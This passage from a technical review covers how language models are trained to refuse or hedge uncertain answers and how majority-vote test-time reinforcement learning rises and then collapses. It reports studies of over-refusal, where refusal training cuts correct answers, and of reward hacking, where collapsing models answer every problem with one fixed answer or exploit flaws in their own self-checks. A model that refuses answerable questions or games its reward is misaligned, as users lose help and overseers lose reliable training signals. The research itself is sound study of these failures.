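| MMLU, new subjects | 57.0 | 55.3 | 52.0 |

Labels from uncertainty did about as well as labels from reference answers. R-Tuning-U, the version trained on uncertainty labels, was ahead in all six comparisons on ParaRel and in two of six on MMLU. Both versions also beat agreement measured at test time, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. By contrast, the probes that Kossen and colleagues trained on semantic entropy did worse than the entropy itself. R-Tuning differs from those probes in that it changes the whole model, including its answers, and its confidence score also uses the answer's probability.

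### Which answers each version mislabels

R-Tuning labels each question by whether the model answered it correctly. It would mark the 70 confident errors "unsure" and the 120 uncertain right answers "sure", so it mislabels none of the four cells, apart from mistakes in matching answers to references. Chance still affects the labels, because the model gets only one attempt at each question. If it answers a question correctly 30% of the time, that question has a 30% chance of ending with "I am sure".

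R-Tuning-U mislabels both confident wrong answers and uncertain right ones. It also marks a fixed share of questions "unsure", which adds more errors if the model is good. In the invented set, 250 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so marking 500 "unsure" must mislabel at least 250 right ones, however well the entropy ranks them. Suppose the procedure marks all 300 uncertain answers and fills the quota with 200 confident ones, 180 of them right. It then marks 300 of the 750 right answers "unsure". The quota caused fewer errors in the original experiments, where the models' initial accuracy on ParaRel was about 40% or less.

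Keeping the reference answers makes one of the two mistakes less harmful. When the model repeats a myth every time it is asked a question, the training example contains the true answer followed by "I am sure". Nothing in the example is false, and the label would be right if the model learned the true answer from it. But on new questions of the same kind, the model will still repeat its old myths, and training has taught it to say it is sure of them.

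Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers to questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "I don't know", and these results show more plainly how refusal reduces the number of right answers. The 13-billion-parameter Llama trained this way answered 44% of ParaRel questions on familiar subjects and got 87% of those right, or 38 right answers per 100 questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 67 per 100 right. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to refuse answered only about 10% of MMLU questions on familiar subjects and 13% on new ones.

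Developers want a model to refuse questions that have no answer, such as questions about why mice can catch cats or about creatures that do not exist. Models trained with "I am unsure" expressed doubt on 87% to 99% of such questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35% of them.

### Two causes of over-refusal

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied label noise) examines over-refusal and reports that refusal training based on correctness lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. The training labels came from reference answers, so errors in using uncertainty to label questions cannot explain the drop.

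One cause that Zhu and colleagues identify is that similar questions receive opposite labels. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.52 on one question about rivers and 0.48 on another. With a cutoff at 0.5, the first keeps its answer and the second becomes "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions almost identically. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the questions and found many such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

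Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" training examples for every example that kept its answer. Where a model cannot tell the two kinds apart, imitating this mix means refusing with a probability of about 80%. Greedy decoding then makes the model refuse every time.

The other cause is that the model changes during training while its labels do not. Fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge it already has, so it may become able to answer a question that is still labeled "I don't know". To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions it already answered best, without any refusals. The probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. Even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, so the share of questions the model learned to answer was probably much smaller.

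### A remedy that refuses more

Their remedy, CRaFT, removes the training questions most likely to cause either conflict:

1. Measure how often the model answers each training question correctly, and how certain it is. For multiple-choice questions, both figures come from the probabilities of the options. For open questions, they come from ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and most certainly, then measure again.
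3. Discard any question that the model originally got wrong but on which the copy did not get worse.
4. Among the questions it got right, keep the most certain. Among the remaining wrong ones, keep the least certain and change their answers to "I don't know".
5. Train the original model on the result.

This procedure uses only two of the four cells, the confident right answers and the uncertain wrong ones. This avoids teaching the model to express doubt about correct answers that it gives inconsistently. But it also leaves out confident errors, so the model is not trained to refuse in those cases, and Cheang and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests that training on uncertain errors would generalize poorly to confident ones.

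Zhu and colleagues judge the trained model by a score that compares it with the original:

score = right − wrong × (right before / wrong before)

The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B. Refusals are what remains after right and wrong answers.

| Test and training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MMLU, refusal training by correctness | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 |
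| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA, original model | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA, refusal training by correctness | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA, CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 21.5 |

Models trained with CRaFT score best on both tests, but they refuse more often than those trained with the method CRaFT was meant to correct. On MMLU, CRaFT reduced right answers by 10.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 12.0. Across two models and four tests, it led to fewer right answers than the simpler training in seven of eight comparisons.

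The score favors CRaFT because of how it penalizes errors. On MMLU, a wrong answer loses 66.8/33.1, or about two points. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 67% chance of being right, a threshold equal to its original accuracy. The model would score better by refusing a question it would get right 60% of the time. That penalty may suit medical advice, but a user who wanted a best guess would call many of these refusals over-refusal.

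### Hedges that match agreement between samples

Hedging avoids some of this drawback, since the user still gets the answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train a model to hedge each answer according to how consistently it gives that answer. They sample ten answers per question and define an answer's confidence as the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. They then convert this number into a phrase, using a table based on studies of how people interpret such phrases. Confidence above 0.9 becomes "certain", 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", and anything up to 0.1 becomes "impossible". Another language model rewrites the answer to include the phrase.

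All ten hedged answers, including the rare ones, go into the training data. Training is meant to change only how the model words its answers, not how likely it is to give each one. No step uses a reference answer.

For the invented answers about cracking your knuckles, the procedure gives these hedges, assuming that the arthritis answer contradicts both of the others:

| Sampled answer | Count | Other samples that do not contradict it | Confidence | Hedge |
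|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may develop arthritis | 8 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | Quite likely |
| Nothing harmful happens | 1 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | Almost impossible |
| There is no good evidence of harm | 1 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | Almost impossible |

By the usual measure of faithfulness, these hedges are nearly perfect. Write D for how decisive a claim sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C for the model's confidence in it. The score of an answer is

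F = 1 − average of |D − C| over its claims

If "quite likely" sounds like 0.75, the myth scores 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If all ten samples repeated the myth, the hedge would become "certain" and the score could reach 1. The formula ignores whether an answer is true, so a model can state a myth without hedging, hedge a true answer and still be completely faithful. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

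The training works well by the researchers' own measure. They average F within each of ten confidence bands and then across the bands, so that the most common confidence level doesn't dominate. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, training raised the score of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters from 0.52 to 0.78, while a prompt asking for hedges raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored nearly as high on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on any of the three.

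A badly chosen hedging phrase can turn a correct answer into a false statement. After training, 34% of the same model's PopQA answers contained the word "impossible" and 20% "almost impossible". "It is impossible that Smith directed the film" means that Smith did not direct it, which is false if Smith did. A milder set of phrases, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", scored 0.80 for faithfulness, so a developer can avoid "impossible" without reducing faithfulness.

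### Rewarding a model for judging its own hedges

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google (2026) have since used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they train models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. Another model then rewrites the scores as hedges, so a developer can adapt the wording to different readers without repeating the training.

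The main reward is for scores that match agreement between samples. The model must also predict how well its scores match. Let G be the share of sentences whose score is close enough to the measured agreement, and P the model's prediction of that share. The method computes

Z = 1 − (P − G)²

and, for answers whose faithfulness reward is above their group's average, multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. Suppose three of an answer's four sentences have suitable scores, so G is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 1.75. Since the multiplier never falls below 1, the method also puts more weight on faithfulness than ordinary reinforcement learning does, which may account for part of its advantage.

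Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten question sets, including mathematics. The faithfulness score below refines the banded average, and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence, measured by agreement, and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
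|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With self-judgment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-judgment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The self-judgments made the largest difference for Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning improved on PopQA but not on most other datasets. Both trained models were more faithful than larger commercial models specially prompted to hedge, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61).

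Unlike Eikema and colleagues' method, Liu and colleagues' method needs reference answers, because its full reward also counts correctness and the match between confidence and accuracy. They included these terms to protect accuracy and calibration, which earlier faithfulness methods sometimes damaged. Even so, adding self-judgment made Llama's hedges more faithful, but its confidence matched its accuracy less well than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

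### How often models hedge true and false answers

None of this shows how models hedge without being asked to. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured that in *Wrong with Confidence*, using five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked 142 factual questions, both in full and with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked only for an accurate and concise answer. Two of the researchers marked the answers and coded their wording.

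The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. Hedging separated the two with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, as were 40% of the rest. Labeling hedged answers false and all others true would therefore be correct for about 60% of the answers, compared with 56% for labeling every answer true.

Removing the subject from a question should have made the models more doubtful. They asked for clarification on 34% of these incomplete questions and answered the rest, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They hedged correct answers twice as often when the subject was missing (16% against 8%).

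The coding put plain statements in the same category as ones containing "likely", so some answers counted as unhedged did express mild doubt. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models could not see, which inflated the error rates. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and the results may differ when they reason at length.

Both researchers initially made the same systematic error when marking answers, counting many requests for clarification as wrong. They agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both marked, so comparing their labels did not reveal the error. Sadi and colleagues found it by checking the labels against their written rules, and changed 247 labels.

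### Faithfulness or accuracy

Sadi and colleagues found that hedges are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. They asked each question only once in each form, so they could not measure agreement between samples or tell whether the hedges faithfully reflected the model's own uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether a developer should aim for hedges that track correctness or hedges that reflect the model's uncertainty.

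Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the fullest case for faithfulness in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that models have become more reliable mainly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. To show the consequences, they simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by refusing uncertain questions also removes 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

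Yona and colleagues propose that a model hedge its uncertain answers instead of withholding them. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without suitable doubt, and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis. Hedging every answer would be useless, so each hedge has to reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A developer can train a model to hedge this way without knowing any true answers, because the right hedge depends only on the model's own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues call the confident errors that remain "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

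Eikema and colleagues also argue that earlier training should make a model's answers accurate, and that hedging should reflect what that training produced. They say that training hedges to match accuracy requires reference answers and may overwrite what the model had learned. They accept that such training is valuable where people need risk estimates they can act on.

That need is the main argument for accurate hedges. Someone who asks about cracking their knuckles wants to know about joints, and learns little from being told that the model would give the same answer again. Faithful hedges also become less useful as training makes a model more consistent. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning raised the probability of answer A to 0.98, which makes "certain" the faithful hedge. But A was right only 70% of the time, so the accurate hedge is "likely".

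*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most research on calibration has aimed at accuracy. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also uses "faithfulness" for accuracy, which can be confusing. It calls an expression of confidence faithful if someone who relied on it would feel little surprise on learning the true answer. By that definition, a myth stated as certain is about as unfaithful as an answer can be.

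The two goals differ in practice. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten question sets and found that faithfulness was usually only weakly related to calibration error. They also tried a prompt that other researchers had designed to improve calibration by having a model list facts and reflect on them. On four question sets, the prompt lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

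Faithfulness and accuracy require the same wording for 810 of the 1,000 hypothetical answers. They conflict over the 70 confident errors, where faithfulness requires "certain" and accuracy requires doubt, and over the 120 uncertain right answers, where the reverse holds. Labels taken from perfectly faithful hedges would be wrong on all 190. Accuracy training could correct some of them, but only where something inside the model distinguishes a confident error from a confident right answer, and probing experiments have found a modest difference.

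Better wording could remove part of the conflict. The phrases in Eikema and colleagues' table are statements about the world, so "It is certain that you may develop arthritis" is false even if the model gives that answer every time. The model could truthfully say "I would give the same answer again" instead, but a reader might still take that as a reason to believe the myth.

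## Majority-vote rewards that rise and then collapse

Training a model to hedge mostly changes how it words its answers. Reinforcement learning on majority votes changes the answers themselves. The changed model then supplies the next round of labels, so an error in one round can make the same error more likely in the next. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the questions of a test, without the answers, in a loop of five steps:

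1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Extract the final result from each answer, such as a number, and take the most frequent result as the label.
3. Pick 32 of the 64 answers and give each its majority-vote reward, 1 for a match with the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that rewarded answers become more probable.
5. Repeat with the updated model, whose new answers produce a new label.

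The update uses GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia's capital are "Sydney" six times, "Canberra" three times and "Melbourne" once. The rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each "Sydney" has an advantage of 0.4/0.49, or 0.82, and each of the other four answers has an advantage of −0.6/0.49, or −1.22. Training therefore discourages each "Canberra" as strongly as the "Melbourne". If all ten answers are "Sydney", every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

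TTRL produced large gains in mathematics. The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that were correct before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 problems of varying difficulty.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
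| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model got 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably losing marks for something other than its mathematics, such as failing to state a final answer in the expected form. Training on the easiest level raised its accuracy there to 71.2% and cut the average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624.

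Still, on AMC, another mathematics competition, the same small model's accuracy ended more than 20 percentage points above what a majority vote would have scored before training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers.

### The sharpening rule

He and colleagues, a group that includes Zuo, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to one question. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer agrees with the majority. The odds between two answers follow the same rule as in training with a reward model, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The majority answer's reward is higher than the others' by 1, so a complete round of training multiplies its odds by e^(1/β):

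p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Solving for the new probability p′ gives

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If "Sydney" starts at p = 0.6 and β = 1, the numerator is 0.6 × 2.718, or 1.63, and the denominator is 1.63 + 0.4, so p′ is 0.80. A second round raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.97. Over the same three rounds, the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.30 to 0.02. The formula has no term for the correct answer, so "Canberra" would have risen just as "Sydney" did if it had started at 0.6.

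These figures are upper limits. In practice, training makes one small update and then samples again, so the probability moves only part of the way from p to p′. The three rounds compound only if the penalty is reset each time to measure distance from the latest model. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the probability of "Sydney" would stop at 0.80. But developers often make the penalty so weak that it has little effect. With β = 0.001, a value used in one of the experiments below, the limit after a single round is almost exactly 1.

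He et al. prove that p, the probability of the majority answer, approaches 1 if that answer never changes and training keeps raising p. Under those assumptions, accuracy should rise and then level off. Suppose 30% of a model's samples are right, and its majority answer is right on 40% of questions. If the model becomes certain of each majority answer, its accuracy rises from 30% to 40% and stays there.

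In real training runs, Zuo and colleagues' small model finished far above the accuracy of its original majority vote, while other runs have ended with accuracy near zero. Either result requires majority answers to change, which happens when training on some questions affects the answers to others.

### How training runs collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO collection, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true answers. On three other competition sets, the majority-vote model at first matched or outperformed the model trained on true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

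They tried to prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting still ended in decline, both with majority voting and with four other rewards based on confidence. Combining the settings that helped most only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw the same rise and fall with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On DAPO, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy reached by training on true answers. After the collapse, it responded to almost every problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer.

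A model that answers "7" to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because all its samples agree and each one receives a reward of 1. Reinforcing the majority answer to each problem separately would not produce this behaviour, since different problems start with different majority answers. The model has to learn to give the same answer to every problem, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems this is easier to learn than the mathematics.

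The confidence rewards that He and colleagues compared failed in different ways:

- Majority voting declined slowly, as did self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short.
- Two rewards that average over tokens, one using entropy and the other log-probability, led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average.

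He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would reduce the bias towards short answers. It probably would, but one of the two rewards that led to repetition uses the same formula.

To see what happens to individual questions, they also trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using the reward based on average log-probability instead of majority voting. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

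### Small training sets and different models

He et al. varied the training set from 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. It was also stable on the 40 problems of a competition test, which may explain why majority-vote training has worked well on test sets.

There are two plausible explanations, and both may be right. He and colleagues think that a model trained on a few problems learns isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they found that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32. Shafayat and colleagues point out that in a small set, the samples for each question soon all agree. The advantages are then 0 and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples still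 differ, so training continues to reward agreement.

A model can learn wrong answers even when training is stable. He et al. chose 32 problems on which nearly all the original majority answers were wrong. The model's answers to these problems converged on wrong ones, although its accuracy on other tests improved.

Models also differ in how soon they collapse. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained to reason remained stable. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to predict which models are worth training on true answers. Among seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from such training, and the test needed less than a fifth as many tokens as the training did.

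They say this test needs no reference answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would give, which can't be measured without references. A developer without reference answers could instead watch for a sudden jump in agreement, which came just as accuracy fell in Shafayat and colleagues' runs. Most of the models in these experiments had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show how long a leading model could train before collapsing.

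### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A majority label can be wrong because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because a small sample happened to favor it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. The analysis assumes a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability ρ.

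If ρ is below one half, the underlying majority is wrong, meaning the answer that would win with an unlimited number of samples. Let V be the probability that a vote among m samples differs from the underlying majority. The label is then wrong with probability V if the underlying majority is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong. V shrinks quickly as m grows:

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The exact values for two cases show what additional samples can and cannot do.

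| Chance that a sample is right | Chance of a wrong label, 9 samples | Chance of a wrong label, 101 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 2% |
| 40% | 73% | 98% |

With more samples, the model that is usually right almost always gets a correct label, while the model that is usually wrong no longer gets the occasional correct label by chance. Haoyu Wang and colleagues tested 16, 32 and 64 samples per question and found that larger votes gave steadier labels and steadier improvement. But they conclude that when the model's most common answer is wrong, correcting it generally requires outside information.

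In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all of its majority labels were wrong. Agreement among its samples rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but the run does show that using a small training set does not prevent collapse when the model almost never finds the right answer.

The same model started from a much higher accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro test, and TTRL reduced it from 39.5% to 10.9%. On the same questions, a version of the model specialized in mathematics improved from 55.2% to 65.9%. These are scores at the end of training. Haoyu Wang and colleagues prefer them to the best score during training because a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop.

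### Removing the wrong labels

The strongest evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse comes from an experiment that removed them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a different group trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO. With ordinary majority-vote labels, the models improved and then deteriorated rapidly, and label accuracy was already falling before the sharp drop. Training was stable when the researchers gave zero weight to every question whose majority label was wrong. They found the same pattern with Phi-4-mini and on logic puzzles.

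Removing these questions also removes many of the hardest ones, which might explain the stability. But Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving on DAPO when they trained it with true answers, so hard questions alone do not cause a collapse. The collapse apparently comes from hard questions with wrong labels. The experiment tests the cause but is not a usable remedy, because finding the wrong labels required a reference answer for every question.

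### Remedies and the information they need

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. The remedies for collapse differ mainly in how much independent evidence they add.

| Remedy | Outside information | Effect on a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
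| Smaller updates after weak votes | None | Slows its effect if agreement is low |
| Labels fixed before training | None | Keeps the wrong label but prevents new ones |
| Early stopping | True answers for a small validation set | Ends training before the collapse |
| Checks with code | Results of running a program | Can overturn it |
| True answers for selected questions | True answers for 20% of questions | Corrects it where selected |

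Haoyu Wang and colleagues reduce the influence of weak votes. Their method applies DPO to pairs made of an answer that matches the majority and one that doesn't. Let ν be the probability that the current model already assigns to the labeled winner beating the loser, and κ the share of samples that agree with the majority. Each pair gets a weight proportional to

ν^(1/(2κ))

Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν equal to 0.9 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.58 and 0.42 if 90% of the samples agree, and 0.73 and 0.27 if only 30% agree. The weaker vote puts more weight on the pair that the model already ranks in the labeled order. The model has less to learn from that pair, so the upper limit on the size of the update falls by about a fifth.

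The method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, although that count includes two in which every method collapsed. On the MMLU-Pro questions where TTRL reduced the small model's accuracy to 10.9%, this method raised it to 45.3%. But it does little about confident errors, because most samples agree on them. It also stores the answers to a question once all the samples agree, and trains on them again if the majority later changes. This improved accuracy in one test, but if the stored answer is a myth, the method will train the model back toward it after a later correction.

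Other methods also try to get more from the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding information about less frequent answers. Keeping that information would give "Canberra" some credit, but the counts alone cannot show that it deserves more than "Sydney".

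Shafayat and colleagues used the original model to label every question before training and never updated the labels. Training was much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with labels that changed. This makes sense if the collapse comes from learning to give one answer to everything, because with fixed labels, answering "7" every time earns a reward only on the questions already labeled "7". But labels that are wrong at the start are never corrected.

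Training only on easier questions also delayed the decline. Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO questions on which the original model's samples agreed most, a method that needs no reference answers. Performance became comparable to that from training on the full set with true answers, even though they trained for three passes. On common misconceptions, the same selection would keep the myths the model repeats most consistently.

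Early stopping requires a few problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used it to choose when to stop. Accuracy on several other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so the small set was enough to choose a good stopping point. Stopping there keeps the early gains but gives up any improvement that better labels would have allowed later.

Running code can provide evidence for an answer without a reference answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each solution into a short program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's final answer. If they match, the solution gets extra votes. Suppose six of ten solutions give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20. If two of the solutions that give 15 match their programs' output, and each matching solution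 counts as five votes, 15 wins by 11 votes to 6.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8%. On MATH-500 the gain was smaller, from 73.0% to 74.6%, and came mostly from the harder levels. The check should be better at catching arithmetic mistakes than misread problems, because a program based on a wrong reading can reproduce the wrong answer. A Python program also can't answer a factual question such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Liao and colleagues suggest extending the method to other tools, including document retrieval, which would be more useful for such questions.

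He and colleagues trained a model using its own judgments of its solutions as the reward. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is much harder than checking one. Around step 200, the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy later recovered, and the model ended up well ahead of one trained on average log-probability in accuracy on new problems. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, whereas a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

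True answers give the most direct correction, but it matters which questions get them. Li Wang and colleagues used true answers for 20% of the training questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
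| True answers for a selected 20%, some votes | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random selection was hardly better than using no true answers, probably because it left about four fifths of the wrong labels in place. The selective method, called CARE, also drops questions. For the two larger models, it keeps the 25% of questions whose majority labels look most reliable, obtains true answers for another 20% and drops the remaining 55%. Part of its advantage comes from dropping questions, since the random method also did better when it trained only on the questions with true answers.

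CARE chooses the questions by estimating how much a true answer would change the advantages. In the example with six "Sydney" answers, the majority label gives each "Canberra" answer an advantage of −1.22, while the true label gives it 1.53. Over all ten answers, the distance between the two sets of advantages is 6.0, close to the maximum of 6.3. CARE cannot calculate this distance without the true answer, so it trains two small classifiers to predict which labels are wrong and how much correcting them would matter. The classifiers use the model's activations, the distribution of its answers and the length of each answer, and they learn from the true answers already obtained.

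If all ten answers are "Sydney", that distance is zero. Every answer gets the same reward, 1 under the majority label or 0 under the true label, so all the advantages are 0. GRPO therefore cannot train the model to answer "Canberra" if no sample contains it, even with a correct label. The developer would have to put the right answer into the training data, for instance as an example to imitate.

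## When wrong majority labels cancel out

Majority-vote training can make a model much more accurate than its original votes, even though many of the labels it learns from are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this gain to the training step, which combines many questions. The sharpening rule can't explain the gain, because it treats each question separately and only strengthens the answer that is already ahead. Their measurements are the strongest evidence so far that wrong self-derived labels can do little harm.

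### One update for many questions

A model has a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each training step changes them for a whole batch of questions at once. For each question, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction of change that makes rewarded answers more probable. Under GRPO, the gradient of question i is

gᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∇ ln π(yᵢⱼ)

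Here yᵢⱼ is the question's jth sampled answer, Aᵢⱼ is that answer's advantage, and ∇ ln π(yᵢⱼ) is the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. The step adds up the gradients of all B questions:

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

Replacing true labels with majority labels changes gᵢ, the gradient from question i, only if the majority is wrong on that question. Even then, a question's own gradient has little influence on its answers. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed that question's output less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output.

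Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. They calculated that a small step along the majority-vote update would still raise the expected true reward on 82% of them. Training on the other questions in the batch presumably reinforces habits that help on all questions, such as careful algebra or a clearly stated final answer.

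### Shrinkage and misdirection

To measure the harm from wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it:

G_majority = (1 − s) G_true + M

The number s is the shrinkage, the share of the true-label update that majority voting fails to deliver. M is the misdirection. If R is the length of M divided by the length of G_true, the cosine between the two updates is

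(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²)

With s = 0.2 and R = 0, the cosine is 1, so the update points in the right direction but is 20% too short. With s = 0 and R = 0.5, the cosine is 0.89, so the update points 27 degrees away from the right direction.

Whether misdirection matters in a large batch depends on how vectors add. The squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared lengths plus the dot products of all the pairs. For B vectors of length L whose average pairwise cosine is ρ, this gives

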